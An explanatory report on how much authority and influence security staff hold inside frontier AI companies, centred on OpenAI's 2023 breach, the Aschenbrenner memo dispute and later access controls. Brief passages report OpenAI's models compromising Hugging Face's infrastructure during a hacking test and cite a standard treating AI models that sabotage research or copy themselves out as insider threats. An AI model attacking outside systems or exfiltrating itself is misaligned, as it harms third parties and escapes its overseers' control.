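# Authority and influence of security staff inside frontier AI companies

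## What security staff do and where their authority comes from

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual American examples. Its security staff protect its systems, secrets, data and people from theft, intrusion and sabotage, and usually report to a chief information security officer (CISO). Much of their work is similar to security work at any large software firm: they decide who may open which files, monitor logs for odd behaviour, patch machines, attack the company's own defences to find weaknesses, screen new employees and respond to break-ins. The main difference is that an intruder could steal a frontier model, which many governments would like to have.

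A security team can describe a weakness precisely and still fail to get it fixed, because the fix would slow the researchers down. Whether it succeeds depends partly on its formal authority and informal influence. Formal authority is the recorded right to decide, block or require something. Informal influence is the ability to change decisions that belong to others, through trust, expertise or pressure. People considering a job on such a team would want to know how much of each they would have.

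### What they protect, and from whom

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, usually top the list of what security staff protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American nonprofit research organisation, explains why. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power and data and a great deal of know-how, but running a stolen one takes far less. The thief needs some computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

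Algorithmic secrets, the undisclosed methods for training better or cheaper models, are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal it. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each employee access only to the information their work requires.

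The remaining assets include code, user data, test environments and offices. Code holds many of the algorithmic secrets, and user data includes whatever customers have typed into a chatbot. Test environments, where a company tries out unreleased models, became a serious worry in July 2026, when OpenAI's models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

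RAND sorts attackers by their resources and defines five security levels to match. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it, and each describes the attackers whom a system would probably thwart:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random.
- SL2: most professional but opportunistic attackers, who spend moderate effort on any one target.
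- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the few operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

RAND describes the claim of protection at SL5 only as plausible, and in 2024 it judged that level out of reach. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company at that time met even SL3, the middle of the scale and the first level that covers insider threats. That is one author's judgement and may be out of date.

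Security experts consider insiders a serious threat. RAND asked experts to score 38 ways of getting closer to the model weights of an average technology company with only basic protections. They gave bribery by an attacker comparable to a crime syndicate a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success, and a top-priority state operation to plant a job candidate a chance above 80 per cent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's written security standard, which lists "internal employees" among the attackers it must withstand. Anthropic has also told investors that people already apply for its jobs under false identities. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of requirements for the top security level, includes among insider threats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company.

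### What security advice costs

Nearly everything a security team asks for takes something from somebody else.

Restricted access slows research. At SL4, RAND would allow only applications that had passed a thorough security review on devices with sensitive access. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail because they depend on so many outside components. The company would then have to put great effort into securing those platforms or build its own, while researchers waited or worked without them. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Openness also helps these companies recruit, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) noted in summarising the Reuters investigation.

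Security reviews delay work. RAND's SL4 would hold any change to the software that handles the weights for at least 24 hours, so that several people could see it and block it. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. It did so after the Hugging Face incident, and after tests suggested that a coming model might have "critical" hacking abilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold when it announced the slowdown. The pause delayed training directly and launches only indirectly, but OpenAI meant to release these models.

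Third, security work takes staff time. One of Reuters' sources said that in the same month a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. EconoTimes, summarising OpenAI's announcement, describes a quarter of the "product" engineers taking part in a security sprint. The difference matters somewhat, since production engineers keep systems running and product engineers build what customers buy. Either way, a large group of engineers stopped doing their usual work.

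Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, concluded that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI did slow down in August, which counts against taking him literally, but it did so after its own models had attacked another company. The disadvantages described above explain why a firm would wait that long to slow down.

### Four sources of influence

*Decision rights* are the most visible source of authority. The strongest is a release veto, the right to stop a model or product from launching until it meets a condition. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the security team should have a broader veto, "formally and in practice", over network, product and work-environment decisions, and "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises with developers and leadership. The SL3 benchmark, which covers defence against criminals and insiders, has no such veto, so a company could meet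 it with a security team that only advises on launches.

Control of access is a more limited right and a more common one. Under SL3, a personal device that misses a critical update for two days loses its access, whoever owns it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building other staff cannot enter and that even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Whoever grants that approval can refuse people of much higher rank, but may have no say in when Meta releases a model.

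*The reporting line* determines who hears an objection first. If the CISO answers to the head of technology, a complaint about a rushed system goes to the person who promised the system. A CISO who reports to the chief executive can bypass that person. One who reports to the board can take the complaint past management altogether, provided that some director can understand it. OpenAI's board has such a director in Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. Thibault Sottiaux, the OpenAI executive who reassigned the engineers in August, oversees product development, and Reuters reported in November that he had recently also taken charge of the drive to secure the company's internal systems. A product chief can assign engineers to security work, while a security chief would have to ask for them. But Sottiaux also answers for the products that lose those engineers,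 so the trade-off between speed and protection is now largely his to make, and a security manager's objection is easier to overrule quietly.

*Resources* limit what a team can do with the rights it has. RAND's figure for SL3 is two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger, and for SL4 about 100 people or more, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level attackers. For a company of 4,000, the 5 per cent rule gives 200 people, which is more than the SL4 figure. Budget and computing power also matter. OpenAI's measures after the Hugging Face incident included more spending on AI systems that monitor the agents it tests, and those systems need computing power that researchers could otherwise use. In November OpenAI announced plans for another internal security sprint involving an outside firm, Cathedral. A sprint adds people quickly, but they then return to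 their old jobs. A permanent team of half the size may have more influence because it doesn't depend on borrowed staff.

*Informal standing* is the hardest source of authority to see from outside. It rests on reputation and personal connections. Companies try to gain some of it by hiring people who already have it. OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security in August 2025, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that watch for risks among its own staff. An executive who has never met a foreign intelligence officer may well defer to someone who has. A lack of standing is easier to document. Some OpenAI employees who took security concerns to the company's top leaders and board, the best channel available, concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.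 OpenAI disputes this account and says it invests heavily in security.

### Security staff, safety researchers and security-minded employees

Press coverage tends to confuse three groups. Security staff protect the company's assets. Safety researchers study whether the models behave as intended, what harm they could do, and how to prevent it. Security-minded employees hold other jobs in the company, often in research, and press it to protect itself better.

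The groups differ most in what they may decide. A security manager can usually close an account or refuse a request for access. A researcher who writes to the board about weak defences has no such authority, so the company can ignore even a well-founded letter without overruling anyone. Security staff can also hold power over the other two groups because they run employee monitoring.

Several of the best-known cases concern safety researchers or security-minded employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called a "breach of trust", and the two sides disagree about the reasons. The headline of the Associated Press report, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), identifies them as safety researchers. Their dismissal may affect how freely anyone at OpenAI speaks up, but it is poor evidence about the authority of its security team. The warnings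 in the Reuters investigation came from people it describes only as employees.

The line between security and safety work has also begun to blur. When a model under test attacks another company, preventing a repeat takes both security work, to seal the test environment, and safety work, to find out why the model did it. Staff from either side might have given the warning or had the right to stop the test.

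### How to judge a case

Five questions bring out how much a warning weighed. They apply alike to the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

To understand a warning, it helps to know who gave it, which channel it went through, who decided how to respond, and what changed. Knowing who gave it shows whether that person had formal authority or only an opinion. The channel shows whether they escalated, which means taking a concern past their own manager to executives, the board, a regulator or the public. People seldom risk this while the ordinary route works. The person who decides is often not the one who heard the warning. A closed account or a postponed training run counts as a change, but a meeting about the problem does not.

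A change that follows a warning may have another cause, so the most important question is what triggered it. At OpenAI, some employees were raising concerns before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A quarter of the production engineers moved in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident. Judging by the dates, the incident prompted the move after years of complaints had not, although management may have learned from the complaints where to look first.

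The evidence is thin in places. Reuters relied on five unnamed people, and the figure of a quarter comes from only one of them. The Financial Times cited a person familiar with each company's plans. Such sources know things that no public document contains, but they may also hold a grudge or describe a company that has changed since they left. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. That statement and a former employee's memory of an open system can both be accurate if they describe different years.

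The larger distortion comes from cases that reporters never hear about. If a security engineer notices that too many people can read a sensitive folder and the manager restricts access that afternoon, there is no leak, lawsuit or angry former employee to produce a story. Known cases therefore include too many refusals, and averaging over them would underrate the influence of security staff. Undisclosed and undiscovered attacks bias the record in the opposite direction. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intruders of that class mostly go undiscovered for years. Some ignored warnings have thus led to damage that nobody has yet traced back to them. The relative size of the two biases is unknown, so the cases can be used to show that a warning failed or that an incident halted a training run,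 but not how often either happens. Eight of the 32 experts RAND interviewed were senior security staff from frontier companies, who could presumably have estimated this. RAND asked them about attacks and defences, and its published interview questions include none about how often their own companies took their advice.

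## OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the memo that got a researcher a warning

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The breach became public in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous people who knew about the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) has the fullest text of the Times article.

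An intruder who reads such a forum can learn algorithmic secrets without reaching the code. The two sources described the stolen material only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge how much it would have helped a competitor.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and they also told the board of directors. A shorter printing of the article, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, mentions the meeting but not the board. However, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes an email in which an OpenAI spokesperson wrote that the company had informed its board and employees that year and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The executives did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

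### Why the executives kept it quiet

According to the two sources, the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

OpenAI's first reason, that no customer or partner information was stolen, is a fair answer to customers who ask whether the break-in affected them. It has no bearing on whether to call the FBI, which also investigates the theft of trade secrets. The second reason, that the hacker was believed to be a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, is relevant to that decision but weaker than it sounds. A private individual can sell what he has copied, and "no known ties" reflects only what OpenAI had found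 on its own. The FBI can compare a break-in with others it has seen, so it might have found a link or given the executives better grounds for ruling one out.

The executives' decision not to announce the breach had some merit. Announcing a breach shows other hackers that the company is a soft target, and this hacker had not taken a model. Few people thought at the time that even a stolen model would do great damage. The Times cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the paper that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had it.

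Some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal AI technology that was mostly a work and research tool in 2023 but might later endanger national security. News of the breach also led people to question how seriously OpenAI took security, and it exposed existing disagreements inside the company about the risks of AI. The employees' concern about future theft was the more useful one because OpenAI expected its models to improve quickly, and the defences that had failed to protect a forum might have to protect something far more valuable within a few years.

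Events in 2024 gave the fear some support. In March, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. In October, OpenAI announced that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had emailed OpenAI staff while posing as a ChatGPT user seeking customer support. Fortune (2024) reported that the attachments held malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data out of the company. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had blocked the emails before they reached any corporate inbox.

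That was a success for the security team, although blocking an email campaign doesn't test the defences against an insider or an intruder who is already reading the forum. OpenAI volunteered news of this failed attack after keeping quiet about a successful one. Two incidents are too few to show a policy, and the Times article may have made the company more open by October. Still, two years later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decided what the public learned about their safety incidents. It is unclear, though, whether newer laws would force a company to report a theft like this one.

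The Times attributed the decision to stay silent about the breach to "executives". It interviewed Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, and quoted him on recruitment and on the company's investment in security, which he said had begun years before ChatGPT. It did not quote him on whether to call the FBI. The reporting therefore shows that executives had the final say on disclosure, but not what the security team recommended.

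### Aschenbrenner's account

The best-known warning from inside OpenAI in this period came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was not on the security team. In 2023 he became one of the first members of the superalignment team, which looked for ways to steer AI systems far smarter than people. He cared about security, but there is no indication that he could close an account or delay a project.

Aschenbrenner told his story in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Patel introduced him as a friend. Aschenbrenner was also launching an investment firm and a series of essays, and he had an obvious interest in persuading people that AI secrets were valuable and badly guarded. But OpenAI had the documents and could have contradicted him on any detail.

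By his account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, and most of them told him it was helpful. He did not mention any change that followed this first round of sharing.

A few weeks later, what he called a major security incident prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. He did not describe the incident. Within days, the leadership made it clear that it was very unhappy with him. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he told Patel. The human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

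Aschenbrenner also said that the HR officer called it racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. Only Aschenbrenner has reported this remark. The officer may have taken a memo about Chinese spies as an accusation against Chinese colleagues. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people from jobs because of their nationality, and Knight told the Times that the company needed the best people in the world and had to manage the risks that came with them. Aschenbrenner conceded that he probably hadn't been at his most diplomatic. About a year after the memo, OpenAI told reporters that a suspected China-based group had tried to hack its staff.

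Aschenbrenner kept his job for several months after the warning. OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him, with a warm recommendation from Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist. Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel whether the promotion came before or after the warning. If it came after, the warning did not hurt his career much at first.

In spring 2024 the company called him in for a talk with a lawyer, which he said quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on the right level of security for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can), and on whether the government should be involved in it. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The company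 questioned some of his colleagues, searched his digital records and fired him. As he told it, OpenAI gave these grounds:

- *A leak.* In 2023 he had written a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that colleagues did this all the time. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he and others pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.
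- *Lack of candour.* He had not remembered at first who received the document, which by then was more than six months old.
- *Unwelcome policy work.* He had told outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. OpenAI also cited a private message in which he had written to a friendly colleague.
- *The memo.* He said the company told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo.

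On the alleged leak, he said that the planning date was no secret, because OpenAI had announced the superalignment team with a four-year horizon. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* likewise noted that, months before he shared the document, the company had published its aim of solving the problem within four years. That is a strong reply to the one line OpenAI reportedly named, but it doesn't answer the more general complaint that an employee sent internal planning outside the company, which an employer could object to whatever the document contained. To that, he replied that everyone did it and that a few dozen former colleagues had since told him the firing was "insane", though nobody else can check those conversations.

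The researcher lost his job a few weeks or months before his first shares would have vested, and if his account is right, the memo was the reason. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, on condition that he sign an agreement. He declined so that he could speak freely, as he did in an interview.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has said much less. In April 2024 The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that the company had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. The other was Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It was not clear what either man had allegedly leaked. When the podcast came out in June, OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

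Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times in July that the company appreciated the concerns the researcher had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security and the 2023 breach. She said the company had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

Accounts differ on who received the leak. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites The Information for an allegation that Aschenbrenner leaked to journalists. In Aschenbrenner's account, the recipients were three researchers, not journalists. OpenAI's statement to the Times did not settle the matter.

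The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Bourgeois denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company accused him of the leak and that his earlier warning decided the penalty. When Patel asked whether the problem was that he had shared the memo with the board, he answered that the problem was the warning he received for sharing it. A company could reprimand an employee for going over the heads of management, hold the reprimand against him at the next offence, and still sincerely maintain that his security concerns had nothing to do with his dismissal. The employee would probably see no difference between being punished for how he raised his concerns and being punished for raising them.

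The accounts conflict over whether OpenAI told the researcher that the memo was a major reason for his firing, as he says it did. In its quoted remarks, the company neither confirmed nor denied the HR warning. The text of the warning would show whether it was about what he wrote or whom he sent it to.

The dates also raise a difficulty for OpenAI, because a warning normally makes only later misconduct worse. He wrote the brainstorming document a couple of months after the company announced the superalignment team in July 2023, so around September. If he sent it out before he received the warning, he could not have been ignoring the warning, and it is hard to see why the warning should have led to a dismissal instead of a second reprimand. He gave no date for the warning, so this remains a possibility.

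Office politics may explain Aschenbrenner's dismissal as much as the memo or the leak does. The Information called him an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to force out Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter written in response, and he thought the questions about loyalty were telling. Izmailov's dismissal fits this explanation, since he too had worked on safety, but it also fits an ordinary leak inquiry that caught two people. It fits less well with the idea that Aschenbrenner was fired for the memo alone, because he does not describe Izmailov as having any part in the memo.

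Later statements have added little. Goldman (2025), in a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner and his hedge fund, repeated the two versions, and Aschenbrenner declined to comment. Some people complained to Goldman about Aschenbrenner's discretion, and two said they had overheard him at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Wang and Aschenbrenner both denied this through spokespeople, and Goldman wrote that the alleged remark was unrelated to the firing. The October 2026 dismissals reported by the Associated Press led to a similar dispute.

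### Whether the memo or the breach came first

The sources disagree about the order of events, and the order affects what the memo could have achieved.

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach, and Morris wrote that the breach led to the memo. By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote the memo first, then sent a copy to the board after an incident a few weeks later. His account and the Times's could both be right if the Times meant only when he sent the memo to the directors. He would then have written it shortly before the forum breach and sent it shortly after.

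Aschenbrenner is unlikely to have written his internal memo about OpenAI's security a few weeks before the breach, because he joined the company after it. The breach happened early in 2023, and staff heard about it in April. OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July, and Aschenbrenner joined when the team was new. Bourgeois also said that the company had dealt with the breach before Aschenbrenner arrived.

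Aschenbrenner was more likely talking about a different incident, later in 2023. A footnote to Patel's transcript supports this, correcting an earlier link by noting that the linked item was not the incident he meant. If so, the Times was mistaken when it wrote that he had alluded to the forum breach on the podcast, and OpenAI's reply about that breach did not address his claim. It would also mean that OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023 that nobody has described in public. The evidence for that second incident is one sentence in an interview and an inference from dates, so it is not established.

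If the incident was the forum breach after all, the executives had already told the directors about it, and the memo could only give them a reason to think it would happen again. If it was a newer incident, the memo would have reached the directors while the question was urgent, as a written warning that predated the incident. Such a warning is far more embarrassing to managers than a complaint written afterwards, which would help to explain why the leadership was so annoyed.

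### How much influence the memo had

By Aschenbrenner's account, the people who could have acted on the memo directly called it helpful but, as far as he reported, did nothing. The directors did not run the company's security, but they could make demands of the people who did, and apparently made some immediately. Through the board, an employee with no formal authority over security thus gained some influence over it, for as long as the directors stayed interested.

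It is much less clear how far the pressure went. "Apparently" suggests that he heard about it secondhand, perhaps from the managers who were angry with him. He named no rule, budget or project that changed as a result. "Hassled" could also describe a board that asked hard questions for a week and then accepted management's assurances. The memo probably affected the leadership's mood, but there is no evidence that it changed OpenAI's defences.

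More broadly, he complained that when he raised security, people told him it was the company's "number one priority", but something else invariably took precedence when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. He gave Patel no example of a measure that OpenAI had turned down, which makes the claim hard to test. It resembles the earlier staff complaints that AsiaOne reported, made when, according to Knight, OpenAI was already investing in security. Increased security spending may not satisfy employees who want a company to slow down.

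Patel noted in the company's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. Most employers would dislike it if a junior employee sent directors a memo calling the company's defences inadequate. Managers can't correct errors in a document they don't know the board is reading, and directors who get memos from every employee will soon stop paying attention to them. Patel's answer was that OpenAI's board was supposed to make sure the company kept to its mission, and it could hardly do that if it heard only from the people it supervised. Aschenbrenner had gone to managers first, and he went to the directors after the managers had praised the memo and, in his view, an incident had proved him right. Whether a company punishes an employee for doing this is a good indication of how much informal influence its staff can have.

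If OpenAI's account is instead the whole truth, the company valued the researcher's concerns, the directors already knew about the forum breach, and he lost his job for sending an internal document outside the company. An employee could then take a security complaint to the board without being fired for it. But the memo would still have had very little influence, because OpenAI considered the breach fixed and thought his description of its security was wrong.

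His manner may have reduced his influence in either case. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner would annoy senior people in meetings to an alarming degree, and a former staff member called him a bit abrasive. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, benefited from the same trait. Aaronson had proposed a way to mark ChatGPT's output so people could recognise AI-written text, and the idea had stalled until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it. Pushing that hard can revive a neglected project among colleagues, but it is riskier with executives whose work he is criticising.

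Aschenbrenner also depended on Sutskever, who had supported his promotion and backed the superalignment team. Sutskever's position collapsed after the attempt to remove Altman failed, and Aschenbrenner's standing must have fallen with it. If he sent the memo before November 2023, the directors who received it may have left too, since the board changed after Altman returned. Within a few months he could have lost the people most inclined to listen to him, for reasons unrelated to the memo's merits.

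HR would have had less to object to if a security manager had expressed the same opinions, because reporting weaknesses upwards is part of that job, and in many companies so is briefing the board. The manager would also have known which weaknesses their own team was already repairing. But Aschenbrenner could be blunter because he wasn't responsible for the company's security. A manager who called it egregiously insufficient would be criticising their own department, and would still need the goodwill of the same executives to get anything fixed.

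The researcher's warning may also have discouraged people who never saw the memo from raising concerns, though nobody can count how many decided against writing one of their own. An employee who hears that a colleague got a formal warning for writing to the board has a reason to keep the next concern within the team, where it is easier to ignore. The day after the podcast appeared, Transformer mentioned a statement by current and former OpenAI employees who wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, many of whom feared retaliation.

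In May 2024, the month after it fired the researcher, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, and Nakasone later joined both the committee and the board. There is no evidence that the memo prompted either step. By then OpenAI had been through a failed attempt to remove its chief executive and had lost Sutskever, and it had plenty of other reasons to want a respected general on its board.

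## OpenAI's tighter access rules of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, the first of them within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). The board gave the committee no power to stop anything. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman therefore helped to draft advice on how the board should supervise his own company, and could then vote on it as a director.

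Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and immediately took a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. As a director he could question managers and vote, but he had no staff at the company and could not close an account or change a network rule. His influence came mostly from his standing as a former head of the National Security Agency. It would be hard to dismiss his concerns about Chinese espionage as unconstructive, as a human resources officer had reportedly done with Aschenbrenner's.

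### When the committee could delay a release

The committee got stronger powers on 16 September 2024, when OpenAI published the results of its 90-day review. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed and Altman left. Morris (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee had gone from making recommendations to being able to delay a launch.

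The committee may not have been able to delay a release alone. OpenAI wrote in September that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". In a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay a release as the committee's and did not mention the board. If the committee needs the board's agreement, Altman has a vote on every delay. The difference may only be loose drafting, but a committee member who wanted to stop a launch would need to know whether the board had to agree.

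The directors' power was also of limited use to security staff because it covered only releases. A security manager who wanted to split up a research archive could at best hope that the directors would hold back the next model until the archive was fixed, and few directors would do that over an ordinary weakness. Regular access to the directors was probably more useful. OpenAI promised that representatives of its safety and security teams would meet the committee regularly, but did not explain who would choose them. Aschenbrenner had received a warning for writing to directors uninvited, whereas some security staff could now speak to them as part of the job.

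### The hiring of Dane Stuckey

Dane Stuckey announced on 15 October 2024 that he was joining OpenAI from Palantir, a data analysis company with many military and government customers. He had held senior security jobs there for more than ten years, over six of them as CISO. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reported that he would work alongside Matt Knight, the head of security. Bloomberg (2024) described the two men as sharing the CISO role. OpenAI had promoted Knight to that role in September, shortly after its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left.

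There is no sign that the job included a veto over releases. Stuckey's statement was about compliance, trust and protecting hundreds of millions of users, the usual concerns of a CISO at a large software company. Two people sharing a post can handle more work, but managers who dislike one's answer can also ask the other. Any decisions Stuckey could make alone more likely concerned access to files, buildings and networks, and OpenAI changed its rules on all three.

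### What the Financial Times reported in July 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its security and was vetting staff more strictly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and other summaries of the article describe four measures that changed how researchers worked.

OpenAI called its main access rule "tenting". Each sensitive project has a list of people who have been "read in", and only they can see its code and data or discuss it with each other. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that during the development of o1, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry, staff could discuss it in shared office spaces only if they were cleared for the project. Tenting limits what a thief can get from any one stolen account or disloyal employee. The hacker who read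 OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 would have learned much less if employees had discussed each project only with people read in to it.

The tents limit what researchers can discuss with each other. Someone outside a tent may spend weeks on a problem that a colleague inside has already solved, because the two aren't allowed to talk about it. At first, a researcher who needed one result from a project had to get access to all of it or do without. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said that more people later got access to what they needed without seeing the rest. This hinders researchers less, but it takes more work to run because somebody has to decide what each of them needs.

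Fingerprint scanners control entry to certain offices and labs. An employee can lend or lose a badge, but not a fingerprint. The scanners are a small inconvenience for people on the access list and a larger one for colleagues who used to drop in. They can't stop someone on the list who means harm.

OpenAI moved some of its most sensitive technology onto *isolated computers*, which never connect to the internet. A hacker abroad has no direct route to such a machine, so a thief has to enter the room or recruit someone who works there. Researchers have to move software updates, data and results on and off these machines through a controlled procedure, and they can't download a fix when a program fails. But a model that answers ChatGPT's users has to run on machines connected to the internet, so isolation protects unreleased work better than it protects a product on sale.

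OpenAI denies outbound connections by default, so its internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. On a typical office network, a computer can contact any outside address that the administrators have not blocked. OpenAI's rule is meant to keep model weights from leaking, according to The Decoder. Weights are very large files, and a thief who has already got inside still needs a way to send them out. Researchers have to ask permission, and wait for an answer, before using a new outside tool or dataset. If security staff handle those requests, the rule gives them a good deal of formal authority.

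The Financial Times's sources said the tighter limits on access to information made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. Nobody has published a figure for the delay.

### What DeepSeek had to do with it

People close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the clampdown sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. McKay wrote that OpenAI believed it had evidence, and that President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, called the evidence substantial. DeepSeek had not responded. McKay also thought the claim would be extremely hard to prove, because DeepSeek had published its model but not its training data.

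The new rules would not have prevented what OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Distillation requires no break-in, since the copier can ask the public product many questions and train a model on the answers. Fingerprint scanners and tents don't prevent that, and SiliconANGLE mentions separate safeguards against a repeat. DeepSeek's release therefore didn't reveal the weaknesses that the access rules addressed, but it probably changed how much inconvenience OpenAI's management would accept. McKay recalled that the release had sent technology shares tumbling and raised the question of how a Chinese startup had built such capable models so cheaply. After that, executives had a commercial reason to guard their methods, even if doing so slowed their work somewhat.

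It is tempting to conclude that one competitor achieved in a few weeks what years of staff warnings had not.

OpenAI had chosen the policy, and hired Stuckey, an executive who could carry it out, before anyone there had seen DeepSeek's January model. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* repeats the opening of the Financial Times article, which says that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and that DeepSeek only accelerated the clampdown. McKay puts the start in the summer of 2024. The tent around o1 must have existed by then or soon after, since the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the model's fitness for launch by mid-September. That month, OpenAI announced that it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", or compartmentalisation, and hiring more people for round-the-clock security operations. Stuckey arrived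 a month later. Such rules also take months to reach everyone, and an ordinary rollout can look like a sudden clampdown to an employee.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the changes were not a response to any specific breach and that the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Knight had made a similar point a year earlier, telling The New York Times that the investment began years before ChatGPT. Both statements can be true even if DeepSeek influenced the changes. Distillation through a public product isn't a breach, and a company can invest in security for years while still letting its researchers read almost everything, which annoys them much less than restricting their access would.

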